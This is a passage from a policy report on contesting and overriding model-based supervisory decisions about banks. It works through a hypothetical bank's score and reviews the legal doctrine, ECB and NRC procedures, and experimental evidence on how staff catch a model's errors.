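The criteria work better applied in sequence than added into a single score. Weight determines whether a result needs a procedure for challenging the model. Legal effect and severity then determine how thorough the procedure should be, and reversibility determines whether it must come before the measure. The table applies this sequence to four typical uses.

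| Use | Legal effect | Severity | Can the supervisor undo it? | Model's weight | Suitable protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examination flag | Usually none by itself | Weeks of staff time | It can cancel the examination but not return the time | Often high | The firm may correct facts at any time; no hearing beforehand; the flag is not evidence of weakness |
| Risk score | Often indirect | Moderate, and lasts until the next score | Yes, but the firm has already paid for closer supervision | Decisive near a cut-off | Reasons, a chance to reply, and reconsideration by an official who can change the score |
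| Capital add-on | Binding | High; one percentage point is €100 million for Larkfield | Partly; the bank may have cut lending or raised money | High if a projection sets the amount | A challenge on all five grounds before it takes effect, unless urgent |
| Fine | Binding and punitive | Small to ruinous | The money, yes; the reputation, less so | Should be low | A full hearing first; proof that does not rest on the output alone; outside review |

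The ratings depend on the facts. If the supervisor published its examination flags, for example, depositors might react, and a flag would need protection closer to what an add-on needs.

For the fine, the supervisor has to choose to give the model's output little weight. It can use a model to find possible breaches but should then prove them with ordinary evidence, such as the daily figures in the earlier liquidity example.

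### Selection for examination

Larkfield might want to contest its place on the examination list before the examiners arrive. American law gives agencies wide discretion over enforcement, and the usual authority is *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985). Prisoners sentenced to death by lethal injection had asked the Food and Drug Administration to act against the use of drugs for that purpose, and the agency refused. The U.S. Supreme Court held that courts should presume they cannot review an agency's decision not to take enforcement action. Congress can override the presumption by limiting the agency's discretion and providing meaningful standards that define those limits.

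The Congressional Research Service's *Judicial Review of Actions Legally Committed to an Agency’s Discretion* places the ruling within a "very narrow" exception to the general rule that courts may review agency actions. It covers decisions made under statutes so broad that a judge has "no law to apply", and some other decisions that courts have traditionally declined to review.

*Heckler* therefore applies to a different complaint from Larkfield's. In the example of 67 flags, the model missed two weak firms. If a creditor of one of them sued the supervisor for failing to act against that firm, the presumption would probably defeat the claim. Larkfield instead objects to the supervisor's decision to act. It would still have little chance in court at this stage, because American courts generally review only final agency action, and putting a bank on an examination list decides nothing about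 it.

Even an agency's discretion not to act has uncertain limits. *Law Enforcement as Political Question* (2025) notes that the Supreme Court has called prosecutorial discretion "absolute" but has also suggested that agencies may not adopt policies that abdicate enforcement. Models make the question more pressing because they can turn many separate choices into something like a policy. If a supervisor examines only banks that a model ranks highly, and the model cannot process banks that file a simplified report, the supervisor has in effect decided never to examine those banks. It is unclear whether a court would call this abdication.

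These doctrines limit what judges can do, but a supervisor can still choose to hear objections itself. Full hearings before examinations would take a lot of staff time, however. If each of the 20 examinations takes ten weeks of staff time and each hearing takes three, hearings for all 20 banks would take 60 weeks, as much as six examinations. A hearing would also give a bank with something to hide more time before its examination.

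Disclosure can also make a model easier to game. The Administrative Conference of the United States' *Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) accepts that an agency's interest in preventing gaming may justify less openness in enforcement than in adjudication, where it has to give reasons. A bank that knew loan growth above 25 per cent triggered a flag might report 24 per cent and push the remaining loans into the next quarter.

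Larkfield doesn't need the formula, though. The supervisor could ask every bank once a year about acquisitions and other unusual events, and use the answers in the ranking. Larkfield would send its contract without knowing that growth mattered, and if it still ended up 17th, it could use the examination to show that it was sound. The supervisor would then have to keep the rank out of the later steps, because a selection decision that needs little protection would need much more if examiners treated it as a first piece of evidence.

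### Urgent measures

Suppose depositors withdraw 8 per cent of Larkfield's deposits in one day, and a model projects that the bank will run out of cash by Friday. Larkfield is due to pay a €50 million dividend tomorrow, and the supervisor wants to stop it, but a hearing on all five grounds would take weeks.

M-25-21 covers a similar problem in a footnote. An AI safety mechanism may have to act at once to prevent harm, which makes prior human approval impracticable, but agencies must still work out suitable oversight and accountability for it. That example concerns automatic action, whereas a supervisor that stops a dividend usually has at least a few hours to decide.

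That is enough time to phone the bank's treasurer, who can say within minutes if the 8 per cent was one corporate customer moving money between two Larkfield accounts, which the reporting system recorded as a withdrawal. Data errors are usually the quickest to check, so even in an urgent procedure the supervisor can hear that objection before the measure and the others afterwards.

The later hearing needs a deadline, because a temporary measure can easily outlast the emergency. The dividend ban could lapse after 14 days unless a different official hears the bank and confirms the ban. The supervisor should also record what harm it expected from waiting. This arrangement suits a dividend, which Larkfield can pay later if the alarm was false, but it works much less well for a forced sale of the bank, which a later hearing won't reverse.

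### Which rules protect companies

Among the current rules on automated decisions, Recommendation 2024-5 of the Administrative Conference of the United States fits supervised firms best, because it applies to "regulated persons" and "regulated entities", which include companies. Under the recommendation, an agency that notifies a firm of an action during an investigation, inspection, audit or prosecution should say whether an algorithmic tool gave a meaningful basis for the action. Agencies should also list such tools on their websites, describe their data sources and offer an effective way to complain about a tool's use or the resulting outcome, which is broad enough to cover all five grounds. The definition of a tool includes software that follows fixed rules but excludes basic computing tools. However, the recommendation is only advice, and Larkfield could not enforce it.

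M-25-21, which sets requirements for agencies, offers companies less protection than individuals. A company's interests can help make a use "high-impact", because the definition refers to the rights and access of "an individual or entity". But the memorandum requires agencies to provide timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate, only for "individuals" affected by AI-enabled decisions. It also states that it creates no rights for the public, so even an individual cannot rely on it in court.

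Bank supervision is not among the uses that M-25-21 presumes to be high-impact, and the Federal Reserve marked all 38 of its listed uses as not high-impact, including both tiering models. The safeguard on appeals therefore does not apply to them. Notice has become weaker too. The Administrative Conference of the United States lists notice of the use of AI among the practices in the previous memorandum, but the minimum practices in M-25-21 do not include telling affected people that an agency used AI. The current memorandum was still in force in late October 2026, judging by the Federal Reserve's *Super Intelligence (SI) Compliance Plan for OMB Memorandum*. (The Federal Reserve now writes "super intelligence" for AI, following an executive order of September 2026.)

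Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects, but it protects only natural persons. As Lyons and colleagues explain, the explicit right to contest applies where the person consented to such a decision or it was necessary for a contract. A supervisor would more likely act under a statute, and in that case the GDPR leaves suitable safeguards to the statute. If software alone rejected Larkfield's candidate for finance director, she might benefit from those safeguards, but the bank would not. Neither the candidate nor the bank could use Article 22 to dispute Larkfield's score.

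The EU AI Act does little more for Larkfield. Its Article 86 gives an affected person a right to an explanation, but not to a new decision, when a decision rests on certain high-risk AI systems and has legal or similarly significant effects. The Act does not say clearly whether a company can be such a person, but this hardly matters here because the list of high-risk uses adopted in 2024 covers the creditworthiness of natural persons and has no entry for the supervision of banks. Both companies and people can complain to the enforcing authorities about a breach of the Act, but that is different from disputing a score. The 2026 amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

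A bank's enforceable rights therefore come mostly from general administrative law, such as the EU's rights of defence, and from appeal bodies. Both mainly cover formal decisions. If the supervisor wants Larkfield to be able to contest a score that comes with no order, it will probably have to add that right to its own procedures.

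## Giving supervisory staff the power to disagree

Larkfield's examiners see the model's output of 3.4 before the bank knows it has a score. They need no new law to object, because a supervisor sets its own working rules, but Larkfield's supervisor has given them no direct way to do so. The formula bases 30 per cent of the score on the model's output, whatever the examiners think of it.

They do have an indirect way. If they learn about the mortgage purchase and conclude that the model is wrong, they can lower their own score from 2.4 to 2.1:

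0.7 × 2.1 + 0.3 × 3.4 = 2.49

The total now rounds to 2. Larkfield is better off, but the file contains a judgement that the examiners didn't hold and no sign that anybody disputed the model. The model's developers won't hear about the problem with purchased loans, so it will recur at the next bank that buys a portfolio. An override would produce the same score and leave a record of the disagreement.

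### Choices in designing an override

If examiners record their score before seeing the model's output, the output cannot influence that score. If Larkfield's examiners saw the model's 3.4 first, they might settle on 2.8 instead of 2.4, and the total would rise from 2.7 to almost 3. Scoring first also makes disagreement visible, and a gap of a full grade is a good reason to look for a fact that either the examiners or the model lacked. The examiners should be free to change their score afterwards, since the model may have picked up something real, as long as both scores stay on file.

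Forming an opinion before seeing the model's output doesn't suit every use. Nobody can do this for 200 banks before a ranking model runs, because the ranking is meant to save that work. With a drafting tool, though, the examiner can write the conclusion in a sentence or two before the software drafts the finding.

The supervisor also has to decide how far an examiner may depart from an output. A free override is quick and suits one-off facts such as Larkfield's contract, but two examiners may treat the same fact differently. A limited override caps the size of the change. If the cap were half a grade, the examiners could lower the model's 3.4 only to 2.9, the total would be 2.55, and Larkfield would still score 3. An approved override needs a second signature, so its value depends on who signs. If the head of the modelling team signs, that person has to admit that the model got a bank wrong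 each time they approve a request. The supervisor could combine these options by allowing free overrides up to half a grade and requiring approval beyond that.

If examiners have to give reasons only for departing from an output, they can agree with one click but must write a memo to disagree. Requiring reasons for every acceptance would formally remove this difference, but an examiner with 50 routine scores to confirm would soon paste the same sentence into each. It makes more sense to require reasons for accepting a score when it is close to a cut-off or far from the examiner's earlier score. Larkfield meets both conditions. A specific question, such as which facts about the bank the model did not receive, is also harder to answer with a stock phrase.

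For some cases the supervisor can assign a colleague to act as a critic and argue against the output. Effective challenge targets the model, whereas this critic would ask why Larkfield's loans grew, which takes one phone call to answer. With a critic assigned, a junior examiner doesn't have to volunteer an objection. However, colleagues may discount objections from someone who was assigned to object. The critic will be harder to ignore if given a concrete task, such as finding one fact that would change the score.

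If the department head refuses an override, the examiner needs to be able to appeal to someone who neither built the model nor is responsible for the decision. That person must have the power to change the score and must answer in writing by a set deadline.

Examiners will not use their power to disagree if they expect to suffer for it. Reprisal is usually a lukewarm appraisal or a dull assignment, which a rule against dismissal does not prevent. Someone outside the department could compare the appraisals and promotions of people who objected with those of their colleagues. Protection should also cover honest objections that turn out to be wrong, because otherwise only people who are certain will object.

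### The ECB's bounded judgement

The ECB gives staff a limited power to override automatic scores in its annual assessment of large banks, the Supervisory Review and Evaluation Process (SREP). Joint teams of ECB and national staff score each bank's business model, governance, capital and liquidity from 1 (low risk) to 4 (high risk). The ECB's *Supervisory methodology 2025* (2025), which underlies the decisions that apply in 2026, divides the work into three phases. In the first, the team gathers data and decides which risks are material. In the second, software compares a set of indicators with fixed thresholds to produce an automatic "anchoring score" for the level of each risk. In the third, the team studies the bank more closely and adjusts that score.

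The ECB calls this constrained judgement. Teams may raise or lower the score "within a pre-defined range" and must document each step. The ECB's description of the principle gives no figures for the range. *The role of judgement in supervisory scores and additional capital requirements*, a 2026 ECB working paper by Bobeică and Oprică, gives it as one notch better or two notches worse on a four-grade scale. The paper cites an ECB text from 2015, and the ECB has since added pluses and minuses to grades 2 and 3, so today's limits may be different. The example below uses the 2015 figures only to show how such limits work.

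Suppose the ECB supervised Larkfield, and the bank's sudden growth pushed several indicators past their highest thresholds. The anchor for credit risk, the risk that borrowers don't repay, is 4. The team reads the purchase contract, checks a sample of the mortgages and concludes that the right score is 2. The team can improve the anchor by only one notch, so Larkfield gets a 3. If the anchor had been 3, the team could have given it a 2 on the same evidence.

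| Automatic anchor | Scores the team may give | Scores out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2 or 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 1, 2, 3 or 4 | None |
| 3 | 2, 3 or 4 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 or 4 | 1 and 2 |

The limits rule out only four of the 16 combinations of anchor and final score. In three of them, the bank looks riskier than it is, so the limits are mostly cautious. The fourth is more worrying because the bank looks safer than it is. A bank whose managers invented excellent figures for one risk would start at 1 for that risk, and a team that discovered the fraud could raise the score only to 3.

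Larkfield's team may make a second adjustment, this time to the overall score. The credit risk score feeds into the capital score, and the automatic overall score is the simple average of the four main scores, so a 3 for capital and a 2 for each of the others would give Larkfield 2.25. Adjusting that could correct the overall score, but the file would still show a credit risk that Larkfield doesn't have.

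The gain in consistency comes mostly from the shared starting point. Teams across the euro area begin with the same number for the same figures, and specialists outside the teams later compare the results. The limits add less, since a team with an anchor of 2 can still give any score. Narrower limits would make scores more uniform but would prevent teams from giving the correct score in more cases. Larkfield's supervisor could keep a range for ordinary cases and let someone outside the team approve scores beyond it. It should also count how often teams end up at the edge of the range, because if many do, the thresholds probably need changing.

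ECB supervisors use their discretion. Bobeică and Oprică split the changes in overall scores between 2017 and 2024, leaving out the pandemic year 2020, into an automatic part and a part due to judgement. Judgement accounted for 41 per cent of the average improvement and 47 per cent of the average deterioration. They then used 474 yearly observations from 99 banks to estimate what drove the judgement part. In the automatic average, a liquidity score that worsens by one grade adds 0.25 to the overall score. After supervisors' adjustments, it added only about 0.07. Credit risk has no separate weight in the average, but a one-grade deterioration added about 0.11, on top of any effect through the capital score.

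Such common patterns explained only 20 to 30 per cent of the changes in judgement. The rest was specific to individual banks, which could mean that teams responded to facts like Larkfield's contract or that they were inconsistent. The study doesn't test the scores against what later happened to the banks, so it can't show which. It found no systematic difference between adjustments for large and small banks, which slightly eases the concern that discretion favours banks with better lawyers.

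In an outside review, *Assessment of the European Central Bank's Supervisory Review and Evaluation Process*, Dahlgren, Himino and colleagues (2023) reported complaints that SREP scoring was mechanistic, left little time for other analysis and produced scores that hardly moved. They did not fully endorse these complaints, and they found no case of a bank that failed after receiving a favourable score. They thought detailed criteria built on slow-moving indicators might partly explain why scores were so stable. Bobeică and Oprică found that the teams' adjustments made the overall score fluctuate less than the automatic one, which suggests another cause and means that more discretion could make scores move even less.

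It is also unclear whether supervisors want more discretion. When Dahlgren and colleagues surveyed 460 supervisors, 36 per cent wanted more room for judgement about individual banks, 32 per cent wanted more consistency and 31 per cent wanted no change. Among the 320 respondents from banks, 45 per cent wanted more judgement. Some interviewees feared that discretion would leave front-line supervisors responsible "without adequate support or cover", and the experts noted concerns about legal challenges and personal liability. More discretion would do little for examiners who are afraid to use what they already have. The experts recommended training built on real cases in which the authority had stood by a risk-based decision.

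### A formal route for dissent in nuclear safety

Some disagreements are about more than a number. An examiner may believe that the ranking model should never be applied to banks that buy loan portfolios, or that the committee had no legal power to impose the lending cap. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects reactors, has a formal procedure for such objections.

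The NRC expects employees to raise a disagreement with their immediate supervisor first. If that doesn't resolve it, an employee can file a non-concurrence against a draft that is still under staff review. Once the agency has an established position, an employee or contractor can file a Differing Professional Opinion, which the NRC says may concern technical, legal or policy issues. A panel examines the opinion and reports to a senior manager, whose decision the submitter can appeal.

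The NRC (2023) made deputy office directors and deputy regional administrators eligible to decide cases, and senior advisers eligible to chair panels. It also introduced a faster track and a meeting at the start of each appeal. Separating the panel from the manager is useful because a manager who rejects the objection must do so with the panel's written findings on file. But if the manager also runs the office whose position is in dispute, the submitter depends heavily on the appeal.

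The NRC has struggled to resolve staff disagreements quickly. According to Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026), its target for completing a Differing Professional Opinion was 135 business days, or about six months, which it sometimes missed. A March 2026 revision cut the target to 11 to 21 business days. Non-concurrences, which had taken 59 business days, should now take 11 to 15. Staff assigned to a case will work on it full time until it is finished, instead of handling it on top of their normal jobs.

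A slow review can come too late to change the decision that staff dispute. *NRC's Decision Making* (Lochbaum, 2017) describes how one of a reactor's two emergency diesel generators exploded during a test at the Palo Verde power station in Arizona. The licence allowed the reactor to run without it for up to ten days, and the owner asked for 21 days and then 62. The NRC agreed, and staff filed Differing Professional Opinions against the approvals. A review that took 135 business days would have ended months after the 62-day permission ran out, so it could have improved only later decisions. A bank examiner who disputes a dividend ban or an annual score has the same problem.

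The new targets also carry risks. The NRC now ranks each objection by its importance for safety and gives more resources to those that rank high. This is a sensible use of scarce experts, and Congress had asked the agency to keep delays in proportion to safety significance. But the agency ranks an objection before fully reviewing it, and the objection may be that the agency has underestimated the danger. The NRC also commits no new resources to an issue it has already dealt with. This avoids duplication, but a repeated objection can be a sign that the first answer was wrong, as it was when tribunals kept rejecting income averaging in the Robodebt cases.

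Mike King, the agency's executive director for operations, told Nuclear News that the reviews will remain as thorough as before. The evidence so far is two pilot cases, which took an average of 7.5 business days. Both were non-concurrences, so they show little about how a panel would handle a difficult objection to an established position.

The NRC has examined the programme repeatedly. In 2001 it set up a special panel of senior managers and a union member to evaluate the programme's effectiveness. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Review of NRC’s Differing Professional View/Differing Professional Opinion Program* covered the same early version. In a later review, the NRC collected employees' concerns and drafted recommendations for the most common ones. The procedure was also on the agenda at the workshop behind the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Report on Improving NRC Organizational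 Culture* (2025), which called for staff to have enough autonomy to exercise expert judgement.

Staff use the formal routes about ten times a year or less, although the agency makes thousands of decisions. The number may be low because informal talks settle most disputes, or because people think filing is futile or bad for their careers. A financial supervisor that copied the programme should therefore record how often objections change decisions and what happens to the people who file them. It should also copy the distinction between drafts and established positions, because an objection to a draft finding can succeed before Larkfield is harmed.

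### Silicon Valley Bank: waiting for agreement

Examiners can also lose time when nobody forbids them to disagree. Silicon Valley Bank, a Californian lender to technology companies, failed on 10 March 2023 after a run by its depositors. According to the Federal Reserve's review of its own supervision, published that April, examiners had already identified many of the bank's weaknesses. The bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as comparable banks. Nobody had used a supervisory model to clear the bank and overrule the examiners.

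The review criticised the supervisory process as too deliberative, with supervisors continuing to gather evidence in a culture of consensus. Staff told the reviewers they had felt pressure to meet a higher burden of proof before reaching a conclusion. Examiners planned to downgrade the bank's rating for interest-rate risk, but the bank failed before they had finalised the downgrade. The review also found that supervisors had not fully appreciated how vulnerable the bank was as it grew, and it blamed the bank's managers and looser regulation as well.

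An override can stall in the same way if it needs everyone's consent. Suppose five people must approve a change to Larkfield's score, and each has an independent 80 per cent chance of approving a justified change. All five will approve it only about a third of the time (0.8 to the fifth power). If each may also ask for one more analysis, and each analysis takes two weeks, the examiner could wait ten weeks while the old score stays in force.

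Keeping a score is a decision too, and it can be just as wrong as changing one. The supervisor should therefore ask which score the evidence supports better, without requiring near-certainty from whoever wants the change. The change still needs evidence, and a supervisor that downgraded banks on a hunch would deserve to lose in court. More evidence prevents some mistakes, but one named official should still decide by a fixed date. If an important fact is missing by then, the official can make the change provisional and set a date to review it.

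### Signs that the power is nominal

A supervisory authority can give its staff the right to override a model and still give them good reason not to use it. Suppose an examiner has 40 scores to confirm, four of which are wrong. Accepting a score takes five minutes, while overriding one takes three hours of forms and meetings. An examiner who accepts every score finishes in 3 hours and 20 minutes, while one who corrects the four errors needs 15 hours. If managers judge examiners by speed, they will rate the second examiner lower despite the more accurate work.

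Much of the effort of overriding a model may come from the software. Dahlgren and colleagues found that ECB supervisors spent much of their time in an IT system with fixed text boxes and templates, and that its design shaped how they worked. They also found bank assessments that staff had barely updated from one year to the next. Adding another compulsory box to such a system would probably produce more copied text. The authority could instead measure how long staff take to accept and to override an output, and shorten the override form until most of the remaining time goes into checking facts.

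It is also a bad sign if managers count overrides against the people who make them. The number of overrides is useful for monitoring a model, because a sudden increase may show that the model no longer fits the market. But using that number in appraisals puts pressure on examiners to agree with the model. The supervisor should report overrides by model and type of bank, and leave individual totals out of appraisals. It still has to catch an examiner who always finds an excuse for a favourite bank, and can do so by having a colleague from another department read a sample of decisions, including those that accepted the model's output, and judge the reasons.

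Other signs are harder to spot. Approvals may regularly arrive after the score is final. Managers may approve overrides that make a score stricter but rarely ones that relax it. Examiners' own scores may cluster just low enough to cancel out the model's, like the 2.1 that would have brought Larkfield below the cut-off. In that case staff disagree with the model but have decided it is safer not to say so.

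Finally, staff who have the right to disagree can still lose the ability to do so. In the speech that ecbwatch discusses, the ECB's Machado listed this among the risks of the authority's own AI tools, warning that people may get so used to trusting recommendations that they can no longer scrutinise them. An examiner who has never scored a bank without a model has little basis for disputing the model's 3.4. Supervisors could have each examiner score a few banks a year from the accounts and loan files alone, and withhold the model's output until the examiner has filed a score.

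## Testing whether staff catch a model's errors

Even if Larkfield's supervisor lets its examiners score a bank first, override the model on a short form and object without risk to their careers, it still doesn't know whether they will notice that 3.4 is wrong. Examiners can accept a wrong output or reject a right one, and experiments on people given machine advice have found plenty of both. The best-documented experiments tested doctors, lenders, recruiters and civil servants, not financial supervisors. Their results show what can go wrong, but an authority has to test its own examiners to find out how often they make these errors.

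### Lenders and recruiters who ignored good advice

Besides automation bias, staff can misuse advice through selective adherence, which means following advice more readily when it agrees with what they already believe. An examiner who distrusts fast-growing banks might accept the model's score of 3.4 for Larkfield but question the same score for a bank she admires.

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, used three Dutch survey experiments to test whether people follow an algorithm more than a human expert who gives the same advice, and whether they follow advice more often when it matches a stereotype, which is called selective adherence. The first two experiments had 605 and 904 participants, and the third had 1,345 civil servants. Participants did not follow the algorithm more than the human expert in any of the experiments. They showed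 selective adherence in the second, but the civil servants in the third did not. The researchers suspected that a recent scandal over childcare benefits, in which Dutch authorities had relied on a discriminatory algorithm, had made officials more careful.

A later experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre used a working model and paid participants according to how well they chose. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues first had 528 members of the public add up numbers for five minutes and decide how much of a loan to repay, then trained models on the results. Next, 1,411 banking and personnel professionals in Germany and Italy each saw 12 pairs of people from the first group and chose whom to lend to or hire.

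The professionals worked without AI, with a "generic" AI that took gender and nationality into account, or with a "fair" AI that did not. The researchers told them which AI they had. The generic AI favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. The full report, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, gives the average results:

| | Lending: units repaid per 100 lent | Hiring: sums solved |
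|---|---|---|
| Professionals without AI | 109.1 | 59.1 |
| Professionals with the generic AI | 109.8 | 59.9 |
| The generic AI's own recommendations | 119.8 | 64.8 |
| Professionals with the fair AI | 107.2 | 59.9 |
| The fair AI's own recommendations | 114.9 | 61.2 |

Even when the AI strongly preferred one candidate, the professionals chose that person only about 55 per cent of the time, barely more often than by chance. They did not follow the fair AI more often than the generic one. Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias. The benefit of following the models may be somewhat overstated, since the researchers did not test the models on a separate set of people.

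The generic AI still affected who got the loans and jobs. Professionals who used it chose Italians less often. The results for gender are less clear. Without AI, the professionals slightly favoured women. The conference paper says the generic AI turned this into discrimination against women. One passage of the full report says only that it reduced the bias against men, and describes a reversal among male professionals. In either case, a reviewer can ignore most of a model's advice and still pick up its bias, because small effects in the same direction add up over thousands of choices.

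Asking the professionals how much they had relied on the AI would not have revealed this. Gaudeul and colleagues found no significant relation between how much people said they relied on it and how often they followed it. A supervisor therefore learns little from a survey in which examiners say they always use their own judgment.

### Doctors who followed bad advice

Medical experiments more often find the opposite problem. The review article *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 per cent of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced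 radiologists, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 per cent.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial held in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. According to NEJM Clinician, a digest for doctors, 44 physicians with 20 hours of AI training diagnosed six invented patients and could consult ChatGPT, which about 70 per cent did. One group got suggestions without errors, while the other got suggestions with serious errors, which the newsletter AI-Rx says were in three of the six cases.

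AI-Rx gives average accuracy as 84.9 per cent with good advice and 73.3 per cent with flawed advice. The difference is 11.6 points, although the newsletter puts it at 14, possibly after a statistical adjustment. If the averages cover all six cases and both groups did equally well on the three without errors, the difference on the other three was about 23 points. The trial can't show whether the doctors would have done better without AI, since both groups could use it. It also doesn't show that training is useless, because there was no untrained group.

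*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, describes an experiment that did compare AI advice with no advice. Wrong advice lowered the accuracy of the 223 healthcare professionals below what they achieved without AI, while correct advice raised it greatly. The review says correct advice made a correct decision ten times as probable, but the original figure was presumably for odds, since a probability above 10 per cent cannot rise tenfold.

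People may be more careful in their own jobs than in experiments. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of automation bias in nine studies and none in four. All four had experts doing tasks that fitted their jobs, while many of the nine used paid online workers with no stake in the result. The radiologists are an exception. They were experts reading mammograms and still followed bad suggestions, although 12 errors in 40 is far more than a working system should make.

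*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial with real patients. The researchers could not reliably tell the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from those of doctors who did not. They read this as strong evidence that the doctors had not simply adopted its assessments. But they compared all the notes together, not just those from cases where the chatbot was wrong, so the comparison might miss a few serious errors. A supervisor who tested staff this way would have the same difficulty if the model erred on one bank in 20.

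### Whether a human check can excuse a bad tool

Many authorities reassure the public that a person reviews every output. Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examined 41 policies that rely on such review and argued that they can do harm. People often cannot do the checking these policies require. The requirement still makes flawed tools look safe enough to use, including tools the authority might otherwise have rejected. When something goes wrong, the person who approved the output is blamed instead of those who chose the tool.

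At Larkfield, the examiner who signed the finding would have to explain why she missed a mortgage purchase that nobody had told her about. The department that bought the drafting software could say she was responsible because she had signed the finding.

Green proposed that an agency should first justify using an algorithm for the decision at all, and produce evidence that people can oversee the algorithm in the way the agency proposes. He wanted the public to be able to examine the justification and evidence before the agency adopts the tool. He did not want authorities to remove the human reviewers and let the software decide.

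The usual reply is that the reviewers in these experiments had poor working conditions, and that better training, task design and accountability would improve their work. The evidence is strongest for task design. *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* (Yan, 2026) reports an experiment with 240 trainee teachers in China. One group chose a teaching plan and a reason for it before seeing the AI's advice, while another group saw the advice first. When the advice was misleading, the odds of a correct final answer were 1.9 times as high in the group that judged first. For example, if 40 per cent of the advice-first group had been right, 56 per cent of the other group would have been.

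When the advice was correct, judging before seeing it made no statistically significant difference, but the estimate pointed to a small loss (odds ratio 0.82, 95 per cent confidence interval 0.60 to 1.13). That loss could matter because a supervisor's model should be wrong much less often than the advice in the experiment, half of which was misleading. Suppose 20 of 200 outputs are wrong, and people who see the output first get 40 per cent of those cases right and 90 per cent of the rest. On Yan's two estimates, people who judge first would get about three more of the 20 cases right, but between three and four more of the other 180 wrong. The loss may not be real, but a supervisor should check for it before making every examiner score first.

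The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra effort or if they had a favourable attitude towards AI. The finding about effort supports keeping the override form short. Explanations are a less dependable remedy because, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, they do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations.

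Warnings can help staff catch a model's errors. In a 2026 trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors with AI training diagnosed six cases with ChatGPT's help, and three of its recommendations contained serious errors. Half the doctors also saw how accurate ChatGPT generally is, along with a traffic light for each case based on ratings from three other language models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other half. But the traffic light would help little in Larkfield's case if the other models were also given the growth in lending but not the purchase.

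There is less evidence on accountability than on the other two, though the *International AI Safety Report* lists it among the factors that seem to affect automation bias. Fear of blame might make an examiner check more carefully, or it might make her accept every output because nobody gets into trouble for agreeing with an approved model. Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed 13 of the professionals after the lending experiment. The interviewees tended to put their employer's interests above their own view of fairness, and they wanted clearer guidance on when to override.

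So the reply refutes the claim that human review can't work. It doesn't meet Green's demand for evidence, because an improved procedure may still miss most errors, and an authority can't tell from the procedure alone whether it does.

### What firms told the Bank of England

In late 2025 the Bank of England held three roundtables, with UK-focused banks, global banks and insurers, where firms questioned whether human review can keep up with their own AI. According to the Bank's summary (Bank of England, 2026), the rise of agentic AI challenged the idea of a "human in the loop", a person who takes part in the system's decisions. Several participants wanted to put more weight on testing, monitoring and limits on what whole systems can do.

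The Bank also runs an Artificial Intelligence Consortium with the FCA, where people from industry and universities discuss AI in finance. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) for the February meeting report that members debated whether a human in the loop is enough as systems become more complex. One member thought that errors might become hard to detect and that firms might have to monitor a system's components in real time, as well as its outputs. The *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) for June record the view that human review is widely relied upon but "may not be practical in all contexts". Members suggested more wargaming, in which people simulate failures to see how a system responds to unexpected data.

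These are the members' opinions, not the Bank's policy, and they concern firms' systems. An agent that makes payments may act in seconds, but speed is a weak excuse for not properly reviewing an annual score like Larkfield's.

Volume is a more serious problem for supervisors. Members also warned in June that advanced models can produce so much research and analysis that the number of flawed outputs rises. Suppose an examiner has 20 hours a week to check draft findings and normally reviews ten. If a language model raises the number to 40, she has 30 minutes for each instead of two hours. She will probably have time to correct the wording, but not to call Larkfield and ask why its loans grew.

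### Planting known errors

An authority can find out how well its staff review outputs by giving them some that it knows to be wrong. Suppose Larkfield's supervisor prepares 200 outputs, of which 20 contain errors, and its examiners override 20. The override rate is 10 per cent, exactly the same as the error rate, so a manager might conclude that the examiners are doing well. The answer key shows otherwise:

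| | Output wrong | Output right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examiners override | 6 | 14 | 20 |
| Examiners accept | 14 | 166 | 180 |
| Total | 20 | 180 | 200 |

The examiners caught 6 of the 20 errors, or 30 per cent, and reversed 14 of the 180 correct outputs, or about 8 per cent. If they replaced each error they caught with the right result, the final results contain 28 errors, 14 that they missed and 14 that they introduced. Without review, there would have been 20.

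The examiners did better than chance: their 20 overrides caught six errors, while 20 random overrides would have caught two on average. But errors are so rare here that even a careful reviewer has many more chances to spoil a correct output than to fix a wrong one.

The best errors to plant are real ones. Larkfield's supervisor could use old cases in which a firm later proved that its loans had been counted twice, or in which an examiner discovered an unusual purchase. Invented errors may be too easy to spot. *RTLReviewBench* (2026), which tested language models as reviewers of computer chip designs, found that tests with artificial errors did not show how many real ones the models missed. Human examiners may differ from models, but the risk is similar if whoever invents the errors thinks only of obvious ones.

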